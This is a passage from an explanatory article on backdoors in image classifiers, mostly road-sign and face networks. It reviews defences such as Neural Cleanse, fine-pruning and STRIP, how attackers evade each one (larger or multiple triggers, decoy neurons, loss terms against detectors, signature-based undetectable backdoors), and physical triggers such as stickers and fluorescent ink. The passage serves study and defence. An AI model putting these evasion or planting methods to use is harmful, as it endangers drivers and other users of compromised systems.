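The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the patch sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a network recognises seven kinds of sign and the search finds these patches:

| Label | Patch size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
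|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 12 | 50 | 4.82 |
| Warning | 55 | 7 | 0.67 |
| No entry | 58 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Stop | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 66 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Yield | 70 | 8 | 0.77 |
| One way | 74 | 12 | 1.16 |

The median size is 62. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 4, 4, 7, 8, 12 and 50, so the MAD is 7 and the denominator is about 10.4. Only "speed limit" has an index above 2, and its patch is smaller than the median, so the method reports a backdoor with that target label.

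Wang and colleagues say a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that figure applies to one label at a time. If patch sizes were normally distributed, a clean network with 43 labels would have about a 63% chance of having one or more patches at least two standard deviations below the median. All the clean networks they tested stayed below 2, so the patch sizes evidently were not normally distributed.

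All six of their backdoored networks scored above 3. One classified 43 kinds of German road sign, and its trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. The search found a patch of about 14.7 pixels in the same place. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the method found the backdoor's target label but also wrongly flagged 23 others.

The patch can also be used to repair the network. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training pictures, pasted the patch onto a fifth of those without changing the labels, and trained the network on the whole sample for one pass. On the road signs, the attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the attack success rate at 95.7%. In the toy classifier, too, only correctly labelled signs with a sticker lower the sticker's weight.

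### How attackers get past the patch search

The simplest way to evade Neural Cleanse is to use a bigger trigger. If the smallest patch for "speed limit" in the example were 45 pixels instead of 12, its index would be $17/10.4$, or about 1.64, and the method would miss the backdoor. In the real road-sign test, detection failed once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture.

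An attacker can also plant more backdoors. If "warning", "no entry" and "stop" become target labels too, with patches of 14, 15 and 16 pixels, the median drops to 16, the MAD to 4, and the index for "speed limit" to 0.67. Four of the seven labels now have small patches, so a small patch is no longer unusual. On the German signs, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels were targets. The patches still reconstructed the triggers well, so a person inspecting them could have noticed the problem.

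A trigger that works only on stop signs is harder to find because no small patch changes the model's label for every picture. The defender can search each pair of source and target labels separately, but for 43 labels this means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with one backdoored pair.

Other kinds of backdoor also kept the index low. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks had highest indices of 0.81 and 1.65, while a clean one had 1.32, so no threshold could separate the clean network from both backdoored ones. *BadEncoder* (2021) planted the backdoor in a pre-trained feature extractor, and every classifier built on it scored below the threshold of 2. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024)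 also stayed below that threshold, but the attacker must be able to alter the architecture, which the user specifies in BadNets.

The search can be unreliable even when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that the search's settings need careful tuning for the dataset, the network and the trigger's shape, which a defender doesn't know. Neural Cleanse is still a common test for new attacks, including *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), and later forms of trigger inversion did well in TrojAI. Searching for a trigger has therefore held up better than the rule of flagging the smallest patch.

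### Test images learned from other networks

Neural Cleanse has to run a long search on every network it examines. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, do most of the computation in advance. They train hundreds of clean and backdoored networks, then create up to ten artificial images and a simple classifier that takes a network's outputs on those images as its input. They adjust the images' pixels and the classifier's weights together until the classifier can separate the backdoored networks from the clean ones. To check a new network, the defender runs the images through it once and applies the classifier to the outputs.

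The method assumes that unknown backdoors leave traces like those in the practice networks. To test this, Kolouri and colleagues ran the road-sign tests with triggers and label pairs that had not appeared in training. With ten images, the AUC was 0.90 for one network design and 0.96 for another. A check took about 20 milliseconds. Their version of Neural Cleanse took half an hour and had an AUC of 0.74, but it searched pairs of labels and did not penalise the patch's size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

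Building the detector takes a lot of computation. Kolouri and colleagues trained 2,000 road-sign networks of each design and used half of them to build it. The detector's performance also depended on how closely the backdoors in the test resembled the ones used to build it. When they built it on 7 by 7 pixel triggers and tested it on 5 by 5 pixel triggers, the AUC was 0.83.

An attacker who had the detector's images and classifier evaded detection by adding a term to the training loss that penalised any network the detector would flag. Kolouri and colleagues say such full access is often impractical. They also found that the evasive networks' outputs still differed from those of clean networks, so a detector trained on evasive networks might catch them, though the attacker could then adapt to the new detector.

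### Removing idle neurons

A user may want to repair a network without first checking whether it has a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the finding in BadNets that some neurons respond to the sticker but are nearly inactive on clean pictures. The method runs clean pictures through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points, and then retrains the remaining network on clean data.

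Two of the three researchers also co-wrote BadNets. The team tested the method on a road-sign detector of the same kind, with a Post-it note as the trigger and random wrong labels. They added a poisoned copy of every training picture, so half of the enlarged set was poisoned. They measured the attack's success as the share of the detector's clean accuracy lost when the sign has a note on it. All figures in the table are percentages.

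| Road-sign detector | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| After retraining only | 85.7 | 92.1 |
| After pruning and retraining | 87.3 | 28.8 |

Retraining alone changed little because clean pictures barely activate the backdoor's neurons, as with the Swedish signs. Pruning removes many of those neurons, and retraining then recovers the lost accuracy. An attack success rate of 28.8% means that the repaired detector correctly labelled only about 62% of signs with the sticker. Some of these errors probably occurred because the sticker covered the sign, as with the honestly trained network in BadNets. Fine-pruning did better on a face-recognition backdoor, reducing attack success from 100% to 0%.

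Liu and colleagues then designed an attack on their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the same neurons handle both normal pictures and the backdoor. The attacker then restores the idle neurons as decoys, with lower biases to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes the network will remove the decoys first. On the face-recognition network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before pruning affected the backdoor.

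This attack defeats pruning, but it also lets retraining on clean pictures adjust the neurons that the backdoor uses. For the road signs, pruning and retraining together cut the attack success rate from 89.9% to 36.6%. Only an attacker who controls the training can carry out this attack.

The attack in *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which lets the attacker choose any target label at attack time, also resists pruning. No matter how many idle neurons the researchers removed, attack success fell considerably less than clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly damaged their road-sign classifier, too. Fine-pruning's central assumption, that the backdoor uses neurons the main task hardly needs, therefore fails for some ordinary networks as well as for carefully designed ones.

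### Checking each picture at run time

A defender can also check incoming pictures without changing the network. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each new picture with others chosen at random and examines the network's answers. Blending a clean stop sign with a yield sign should make the network less confident in its answer. If the stop sign has a trigger on it, the network may confidently answer "speed limit" whatever the defender blends in.

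STRIP measures this with entropy, which is zero when the network is certain and grows as it spreads its probability over more labels. For $N$ blended pictures, with $y_{n,i}$ the probability of label $i$ on blend $n$, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

If the network gives "stop" and "yield" a probability of 0.5 each on every blend, $H$ is 1. If it gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.99 and another label 0.01, $H$ is about 0.08. The formula measures how uncertain the prediction is for each blend and does not directly compare predictions across blends. A network that predicted a different label for every blend, each with high probability, would also get a low score.

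The defender sets the threshold from clean pictures alone. On the German road signs, clean pictures had an average score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.19. A threshold of 0.081 rejected 1% of clean pictures and caught all 2,000 pictures with the trigger. Ten blends per picture were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification. Gao and colleagues write that rejecting 1% of clean pictures always kept missed triggers below 1%, but their own results show 1.85% missed for handwritten digits with a square trigger.

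Trigger size matters less for STRIP than for Neural Cleanse. STRIP separated clean pictures from ones with a semi-transparent Hello Kitty over the whole image, though the margin was narrow. The lowest clean score was 0.0035, and the highest triggered score was 0.0024.

STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on 98.2% of pictures from seven chosen classes but on less than 20% of pictures from two others. Blending can hide the features that such a backdoor needs. The scores of triggered and clean pictures still differed, but a defender would need examples with the trigger to set the threshold. The researchers conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers.

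In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker manipulates the scores directly by retraining the network with extra loss terms, so that blending affects its output on clean and triggered pictures in nearly the same way. The two sets of scores then overlap almost completely, and no threshold can separate them. Attack success fell only from 99.97% to 95.16%, and clean accuracy only from 99.12% to 97.36%. Like the attacks on fine-pruning and litmus patterns, this attack requires control over the weights.

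### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Each of these attacks defeats a particular defence, but a better one might still catch it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The attacker in their proofs is a dishonest trainer who supplies the finished model. The proofs cover two kinds of access to the model, and each proof depends on a cryptographic assumption.

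A trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer uses a digital signature scheme. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The trainer adds a step that reads part of each input, perhaps the last digits of the pixel values, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it answers as the original classifier would. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. This assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers widely accept. But a tester who could read the model's code or weights might see the added step.

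The other result applies even when the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only to a much narrower class of models. These models have one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed while the output layer is trained. In the main case, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x+b))$ from the input $x$, with random weights $g$ and a random offset $b$.

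An honest trainer draws $g$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest trainer uses a distribution that looks normal except along one secret direction, in which the values bunch together at regular intervals. He can then compute a small change $s$ to the input for which $g\cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half in every hidden unit. This shifts each cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign:

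$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot(x+s)+b)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\big)$$

The output layer adds up these values and returns "yes" or "no" depending on the sign of the total, so adding $s$ reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard because of its connection to lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one layer of random units that output zero for negative inputs, but it instead assumes that finding a sparse hidden direction in noisy data is hard.

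Neither proof covers an attacker who only adds stickered pictures to a training set. The full-access proof also doesn't apply to a detector such as Faster R-CNN, where training adjusts many layers. The triggers are exact changes to the numbers in the input, and a signature hidden in the last digits of pixel values would probably not survive being printed and photographed. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think a Post-it backdoor is undetectable.

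A user may be able to prevent such a backdoor even if she can't detect it. In the full-access construction, the trainer cheats only when he draws the random weights. A user can prevent this cheating if she supplies the random numbers and can verify that the trainer used them. Verification is difficult because someone who outsources training usually lacks the resources to repeat it.

Another defence removes the backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible when the correct answers follow a simple rule. If the true function $f$ is linear, then $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$, so the user can pick $r$ at random and query the model at $x+r$ and $r$ instead of at $x$. The attacker cannot place a trigger in $x$ that survives the random shift. Repeating this with different values of $r$ and combining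 the results also corrects the model's occasional errors. The guarantees cover functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and another class with a simple mathematical structure, but nobody knows such a rule for recognising a stop sign from its pixels.

### Trigger or natural feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the training set. This argument does not rely on cryptography.

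Suppose 100 pictures of speed-limit signs in a training set show a small yellow sticker. An attacker may have put it there, or a town may put yellow inspection stickers on its speed-limit signs. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases, which would produce the same trained network. A program that examines only the data would then return the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them. More computing power would not help, because the cases differ only in where the stickers came from.

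The argument is correct, but a defender often knows more than the data contain. A person can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled. The argument therefore applies most strongly to clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned pictures have correct labels. The defender may also know who supplied the pictures, or have a trusted set in which the sticker does not predict the label.

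Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on pictures with that feature changes when they add one more such picture to the training data. To estimate this, they train many networks on random subsets of the data, then look for a group of pictures that strongly support one another's labels. The detector has a theoretical guarantee, but an attacker can evade it by using a trigger weaker than some natural feature, though this would make the backdoor less reliable.

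Existing detectors confuse natural features with triggers. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found a patch resembling an airplane that made a CIFAR-10 network classify almost every image as "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes trigger-like patterns in networks trained without an attacker. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean pictures from sets that also included pictures with these patterns.

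Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, extended the patch search to everyday objects and had similar trouble. They compute a rough patch, search a collection of hats, sunglasses and other accessories for the closest match, and test whether that object changes the network's answer. The method flagged 94% of backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. The 94% figure needs some caution, because the paper describes a test on ten networks of each kind, which cannot produce exactly that result. Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as unintended backdoors.

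If a pair of red sunglasses makes a network misidentify almost everyone, the network's owner has a problem whether or not anyone planted the flaw. Wang and colleagues take this view of their method's false alarms, and report that repairing the wrongly flagged labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But not every strong feature is a fault. In the airplane patch example, a network that labels a picture "airplane" after someone pastes an airplane into it is doing roughly what its owner wants.

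*Pick your Poison* suggests a way to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. The defender repairs the network, then compares how well the reconstructed trigger works before and after. A planted trigger should stop working, while a picture of an airplane should still make the network output "airplane". The test fails if a planted backdoor survives the repair, as the road-sign backdoor partly did after fine-pruning, because the defender can then mistake it for a natural feature.

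## Do sticker triggers work on real objects in front of real cameras?

A trigger that researchers paste into a picture file looks much the same every time. A real sticker looks darker in shade, narrower from the side and blurred from a moving car, and it shrinks with distance. If a sticker has width $w$ and the camera sees it from a distance $d$, at an angle $\theta$ from straight on, its width in the picture is roughly

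$$\frac{f\,w\cos\theta}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$, a Post-it note 7.6 centimetres wide covers about 15 pixels from 5 metres away but only two from 40 metres. One pixel was enough in the BadNets digit experiment, but that pixel was always bright and in the same corner.

The single photograph of a Post-it note in *BadNets* could not show how much these changes matter. The first large test of real objects as triggers used faces instead of road signs.

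### Seven objects on ten faces

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs. In the rest, they wore dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings or one of two temporary tattoos.

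The researchers then used the BadNets method, adding photographs of people wearing one of the objects to the training set and labelling them all as the same target person. They tried this on three network designs common at the time. Each network was already trained to recognise faces from a large collection, and they retrained its last two layers for the ten volunteers. They repeated each attack with every volunteer as the target and averaged the results. The table shows these averages, as percentages, for a poisoning rate of 25%. The last column gives the lowest clean accuracy among the three networks, which scored 99% or 100% without a backdoor.

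| Trigger | Attack success, VGG16 | Attack success, ResNet50 | Attack success, DenseNet | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| White tape | 98 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bandana | 98 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| Earrings | 69 | 58 | 85 | 63 |

Apart from the earrings, the objects worked as triggers more than 90% of the time in 17 of the 18 combinations of object and network, the exception being white tape on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true for VGG16, where clean accuracy stayed at 98% or above for these six objects. In the other two networks, the dots and tattoos reduced it to between 90% and 93%, a drop that an owner who had trained a clean network for comparison would probably notice.

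The attacks needed poisoning rates of 15% to 25%, far higher than in many digital experiments, but the training set had only about 428 clean photographs, so a 25% rate meant about 143 poisoned ones. In another test, the researchers mixed the volunteers' pictures with photographs of 65 public figures, which the attacker could not alter. When the target was a public figure, attacks using five of the six objects still succeeded at least 85% of the time, and attacks using the tape succeeded 68% of the time.

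The researchers imitated poor cameras by blurring the test pictures, compressing them or adding noise. The sunglasses and bandana, the two largest objects, often kept working as triggers after clean accuracy had dropped. Some of the smaller triggers became less effective as the network got worse at recognising faces. The researchers also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and the attack succeeded on 95% of the stills from the video.

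In an experiment directly relevant to the Post-it photograph, they pasted pictures of the sunglasses and bandana into the training photographs, then tested the network on people wearing the real things. The real objects worked about as well as pasted ones. This is much better evidence than one photograph, but the experiment tested only the two largest triggers, and a face in a phone picture fills far more of the frame than a distant road sign does.

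### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about as large as the tattoos, which worked well, so size was probably not the problem. When Wenger and colleagues used image editing to move the earring to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, the attack success rate rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, their success rates fell to 81% and 72%. Maps of the image regions that most affected the network's answer showed that it relied on the face even when the person wore the earring.

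In the toy classifier, the sticker's weight could grow because one input already recorded whether a sticker was present. A real network needs features that can detect the trigger object. In these experiments, most of the features came from a network trained to tell faces apart, and retraining changed only the last two layers. Such a network may have learned little about objects beside the face. If that is why position mattered, it should matter less in a road-sign detector whose layers all learn from the poisoned pictures.

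DenseNet behaved differently. With the triggers off the face, its attack success rate was still between 86% and 100%, but its clean accuracy was only 63% to 82%. With the bandana on the neck, for instance, the attack succeeded 95% of the time, but the network recognised only 64% of people who wore no trigger. The network was giving the target label far too often, so the attack success rate alone overstates how well the backdoor worked.

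The researchers think the network had linked ordinary facial features to the target label. The same volunteers appeared in clean pictures under their own names and in poisoned pictures under the target's name. If a network can't detect the trigger, it has to learn two labels for the same face, and it then mislabels some clean pictures.

### Four defences against worn objects

Wenger and colleagues also ran four of the defences from the previous section on their backdoored networks, except those with the earring trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the networks with the dot trigger, 30% with the tape, 10% with the sunglasses, and none with the tattoos or the bandana. STRIP, set to reject 5% of clean pictures, caught between 11% and 41% of pictures with a trigger.

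The two methods that filter training data did no better. Spectral filtering found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without them lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. Activation clustering found about half of the poisoned photographs but also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones.

The researchers conclude that real objects violate the defences' assumptions. A bandana resembles things that the network already recognises in clean pictures, so it activates many of the same neurons. The correlation between activations for clean and triggered pictures ranged from 0.33 to 0.86, depending on the object and the layer. STRIP has trouble with real objects because they tend to fade when it blends two pictures, whereas a bright digital square stays visible.

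This explanation is plausible, but the two filters also faced an unusually high share of poison. There were roughly 428 clean training photographs, or about 43 per person, so adding 143 poisoned pictures under the target's label made about 77% of that class poisoned. The spectral filter is meant to remove one and a half times the suspected share of poison, which here would be more than the whole class. Running the filters on digital patches in the same photographs would have shown whether they failed because the objects were real or because most of the class was poisoned. The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't have this problem, since neither looks for outliers in the training set.

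### Road signs in three countries

Road signs are flat and standardised, which should make them easier than faces, but traffic-sign datasets differ in size, number of classes and image quality. Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer therefore tested backdoors on several of them in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (2019). A more recent comparison shows how much the choice of dataset can matter.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, trained classifiers, not detectors, with four network designs on German, Belgian and Chinese signs and poisoned 5% of the training pictures. A digital BadNets patch succeeded on average 90.7% of the time on the German signs, 71.3% on the Belgian ones and 87.8% on the Chinese ones. The rate for Belgian signs was only 53% on one of the networks.

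The researchers' own trigger was a patch of fluorescent ink, which is transparent in ordinary light and glows green under an ultraviolet lamp, so a passer-by would have no sticker to notice and remove. For training, they pasted irregular green patches into the pictures, using colours from photographs of glowing ink. At the same 5% poisoning rate, the pasted patches succeeded about 97% of the time on average in all three countries. The next table shows, in percentages, how the attack success rate on one network, ResNet-18, changed with the poisoning rate.

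| Poisoning rate | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1 | 8.8 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 92.7 | 19.2 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 99.6 |

At a rate of 1%, the attack nearly always worked on German signs and nearly always failed on Belgian ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the collections, since 1% of a small collection is only a few pictures. The Belgian figure for 2% may be a copying error, because exactly the same attack success rate and clean accuracy appear in a separate test of trigger size, but the jump from 8.8% to 95.3% does not depend on that figure.

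For the physical test, the researchers put a sign with real ink on a tripod on a closed road. They varied the distance from 1 to 4 metres and the angle up to 25 degrees to either side, by day and by night. At 1 and 2 metres, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time, both by day and by night. At 3 and 4 metres by day, the pattern was not clearly visible, and the researchers give no success rate. At night, the attack worked at least 90% of the time at 3 metres, but at 4 metres the rate fell to 50% at one angle.

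These conditions are much easier than those on a road. By the formula above, turning a sign by 25 degrees makes it look only about 9% narrower. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so the test doesn't show how the car would classify the sign while it still had time to brake. All the reported rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials in each setting. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 74%. The daytime settings without a result should also count as failures for an attacker, since a trigger that the camera can't see has no effect.

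*FIGhost* (2025) also used fluorescent ink on traffic signs, in attacks on object detectors and on models that process both images and text. It, too, reports success in physical tests, and several defences failed against the attacks.

Reif, Stolz and colleagues came closer to the original Post-it experiment in *The Image Scaling Attack*. They trained a classifier to recognise 43 kinds of German road sign and poisoned some of the training pictures with a pasted yellow patch that varied at random in shape, size, shade and position. They hid the patch so that it appeared only when the training program shrank the pictures to the network's input size. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the classifier gave 99% of test signs with a pasted patch the target label, a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour.

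Reif and colleagues then put a real yellow sticker on signs and photographed them. A detector found each sign and passed it to the classifier, which gave the target label with high confidence. They write that this worked reliably from different distances and angles and under different lighting, but they give no success rate for the experiment. A second backdoor, trained with a green rectangle that never varied, worked less consistently. The real sticker had to match the rectangle's shade and approximate position. Variation in the training pictures therefore seems to help a network recognise the trigger under changing conditions.

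### Uneven defences

The results of the defence tests in *FRBAT* also varied by country. The researchers tested I-BAU, which searches for patterns that mislead the network and trains it to resist them, and FT-SAM, a modified form of retraining on clean pictures. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, as percentages.

| Defence | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
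|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 93.2 | 95.3 / 97.0 | 97.5 / 65.8 |
| I-BAU | 12.1 / 94.5 | 82.0 / 94.2 | 85.7 / 43.7 |
| FT-SAM | 0.5 / 95.5 | 93.9 / 95.1 | 76.7 / 59.7 |

FT-SAM removed the backdoor almost completely on German signs but did almost nothing on Belgian signs, so testing it only on German signs would be misleading. Fine-pruning failed on the German signs but greatly weakened the backdoor on the other two collections once the researchers had removed more than 100 neurons. Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored network for any of the countries, and ordinary retraining on clean pictures left the attack success rate above 85%.

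The repair tests apparently used digital triggers, because their success rates without a defence match those for pasted patches at 5% poisoning. They don't show how well a repaired network would resist the real ink on the tripod.

### Lanes and whole street scenes

Driving systems also have to find the edges of their lane, a task that allows a direct comparison between edited pictures and photographs. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used traffic cones and patches of mud as triggers. An image generator added them to 10% of the training pictures, in places where the network was likely to be sensitive to them. The attacker needed to know the network's design to choose those places.

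In one version, the trigger was meant to shift every lane boundary sideways by 60 pixels. Liao and colleagues define success as the share of boundary points that the network places within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. They used one network, LaneATT, to compare edited pictures with real photographs. The cone result for edited pictures is for ordinary lighting.

| Trigger | Edited pictures | Real photographs |
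|---|---|---|
| Mud | 74% | 62% of 50 photographs' lane points |
| Cone | 74% | 57% of 100 photographs' lane points |

The 74% success rate on edited pictures matches the network's accuracy on clean ones, where it also placed only 74% of points correctly. On edited pictures, it therefore put the boundaries in the wrong place about as precisely as it normally put them in the right one. The researchers photographed the cones by day and by night in four settings on closed roads. They attribute the lower success rate there to not having retrained the network on pictures of that kind. They do not report the network's accuracy on the same roads without a trigger, so some of the drop may come from the network being worse at finding lanes there.

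They also edited the cone photographs to add rain, blur or objects that partly hid the scene. Success fell from 57% to between 45% and 49%. They call this drop slight, but it is up to a fifth of the original rate. Trigger size had a larger effect. On edited pictures, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with a patch of mud 40 pixels wide and 32% of the time with one 10 pixels wide. An object far down the road would have the same disadvantage because it would look small to the camera.

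Driving systems also use segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, planted backdoors that made a network label a car as road, for example, or an empty stretch of road as a car. In their main tests on three networks and four kinds of attack, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 91% and 98% of the attacked pixels.

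These figures come from triggers the researchers inserted digitally, usually as faint circles or triangles. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could print one as a sticker, but their main results don't measure how well a printed trigger would work. A printed sticker would not normally be semi-transparent, and it would not stay centred on a car as the camera moved. Position mattered, as it did on faces. The attack that turned cars into road succeeded on 94% of pixels when the trigger was in the centre of a car and 70% when it was outside the car. The kind of object mattered even more. The same attack succeeded on only 1% of pixels for trains, which the researchers attribute to the small number of trains in the training data.

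### Ordinary objects that activate a backdoor

An attacker who uses an everyday object as a trigger cannot stop other people from using similar objects. To see how often such objects would activate the backdoor by accident, Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers wearing 26 common accessories, such as hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. In the networks with the bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories produced the target label over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were especially likely to produce it.

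The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it. This selectivity depended on three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in their clean training pictures. When the researchers removed those volunteers and retrained the networks, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

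In the toy classifier, correctly labelled pictures with a sticker lowered the sticker's weight. Clean pictures of people wearing ordinary glasses likewise make a network learn a narrower rule. Adding correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas made the bandana backdoor respond to far fewer accessories, but it was still sometimes activated by accident.

A broad trigger makes a backdoor easier to discover in ordinary use. If one picture in 100 shows something that activates it, a user has a 95% chance of seeing one within about 300 pictures, instead of the 30,000 in the earlier example. The user might still dismiss the mistakes as ordinary errors, unless she noticed that they all had the same label.

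On roads, colour may keep a trigger fairly specific. Reif and colleagues found that the network with the yellow trigger still correctly labelled signs with pink or green stickers. Other yellow stickers might still activate the backdoor, however, and yellow signs also complicate the attack. Their classifier was slightly less reliable at giving the target label to Germany's priority-road sign, which is yellow. Liao and colleagues chose triggers that looked different from objects already in their road pictures, and report a false-positive rate as low as 8.2% on pictures without a trigger. On a busy road, even that rate would mean frequent false activations.

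Stickers can also cause mistakes when there is no backdoor. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, studied stickers like those that vandals put on signs. In the experiment by Reif and colleagues, a pasted yellow patch lowered the accuracy of a classifier without a backdoor from 97.1% to 89.7%, about as large a drop as in BadNets. But that classifier gave the attacker's label to only 3.3% of the patched pictures, about the share of the test set that belonged to that class.

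### What a moving car adds

Most of these experiments classify one picture at a time. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about three seconds to reach a sign 40 metres away, and a camera recording ten frames a second captures about 30 frames in that time. Whether a backdoor succeeds then depends on how the car combines the classifications from those frames.

Suppose a backdoor makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit in 93% of frames, and the network correctly answers "stop" in the others. If the car uses the most common answer, the attack will almost always work. If the car remembers a stop sign as soon as it has read one correctly, the attack must succeed in every frame. If the frames were independent, the probability of that would be

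$$0.93^{30} \approx 0.11$$

Neighbouring frames from a real camera are not independent, because they show nearly the same view. If the sticker works in one frame, it will probably work in the next, so the true figure would be higher than 11%. But the frames where it fails would also tend to cluster, most likely at a distance, where the sticker covers only a few pixels. A car that could already recognise the sign from there would store it as a stop sign before the trigger had any effect.

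In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic results had suggested. They identify memory as one likely reason. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign at some location, it keeps the result for a while, even if it no longer recognises the sign in later frames.

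These studies tested adversarial examples, not backdoors, so only some of their findings should apply to backdoors. An adversarial sticker may fail on a commercial car because the attacker computed it for a different network. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the car's own network doesn't have this problem. The car's memory could still make the attack fail, because it works on the network's outputs, whatever caused them.

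Memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because he may need to fool the network for only a few frames before the car keeps the false sign in memory. An attack on a stop sign has to prevent the car from recording "stop" and also make it record "speed limit".

Tracking software follows each object from frame to frame and can reject a label that appears only briefly, but a backdoor that works in nearly every frame would give a consistent wrong label. A map might still show a stop sign at the junction, unless the sign was new or temporary. Radar and lidar, which measure distances with radio waves and laser light, can detect a car that a backdoored camera network has labelled as road, but they are much less useful for checking what is printed on a sign.

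## How closely do planted backdoors resemble what a real attacker would do?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers attacked their own systems. They owned the training set, ran the training program and knew the trigger when they measured the result. A real attacker must first gain access to somebody else's data or model without spending more money or effort than the attack is worth to him, and he needs a reason to choose a backdoor over a simpler attack. But he can also study the victim's defences before choosing a trigger, which most test attackers don't do.

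### Replacing a model before the user gets it

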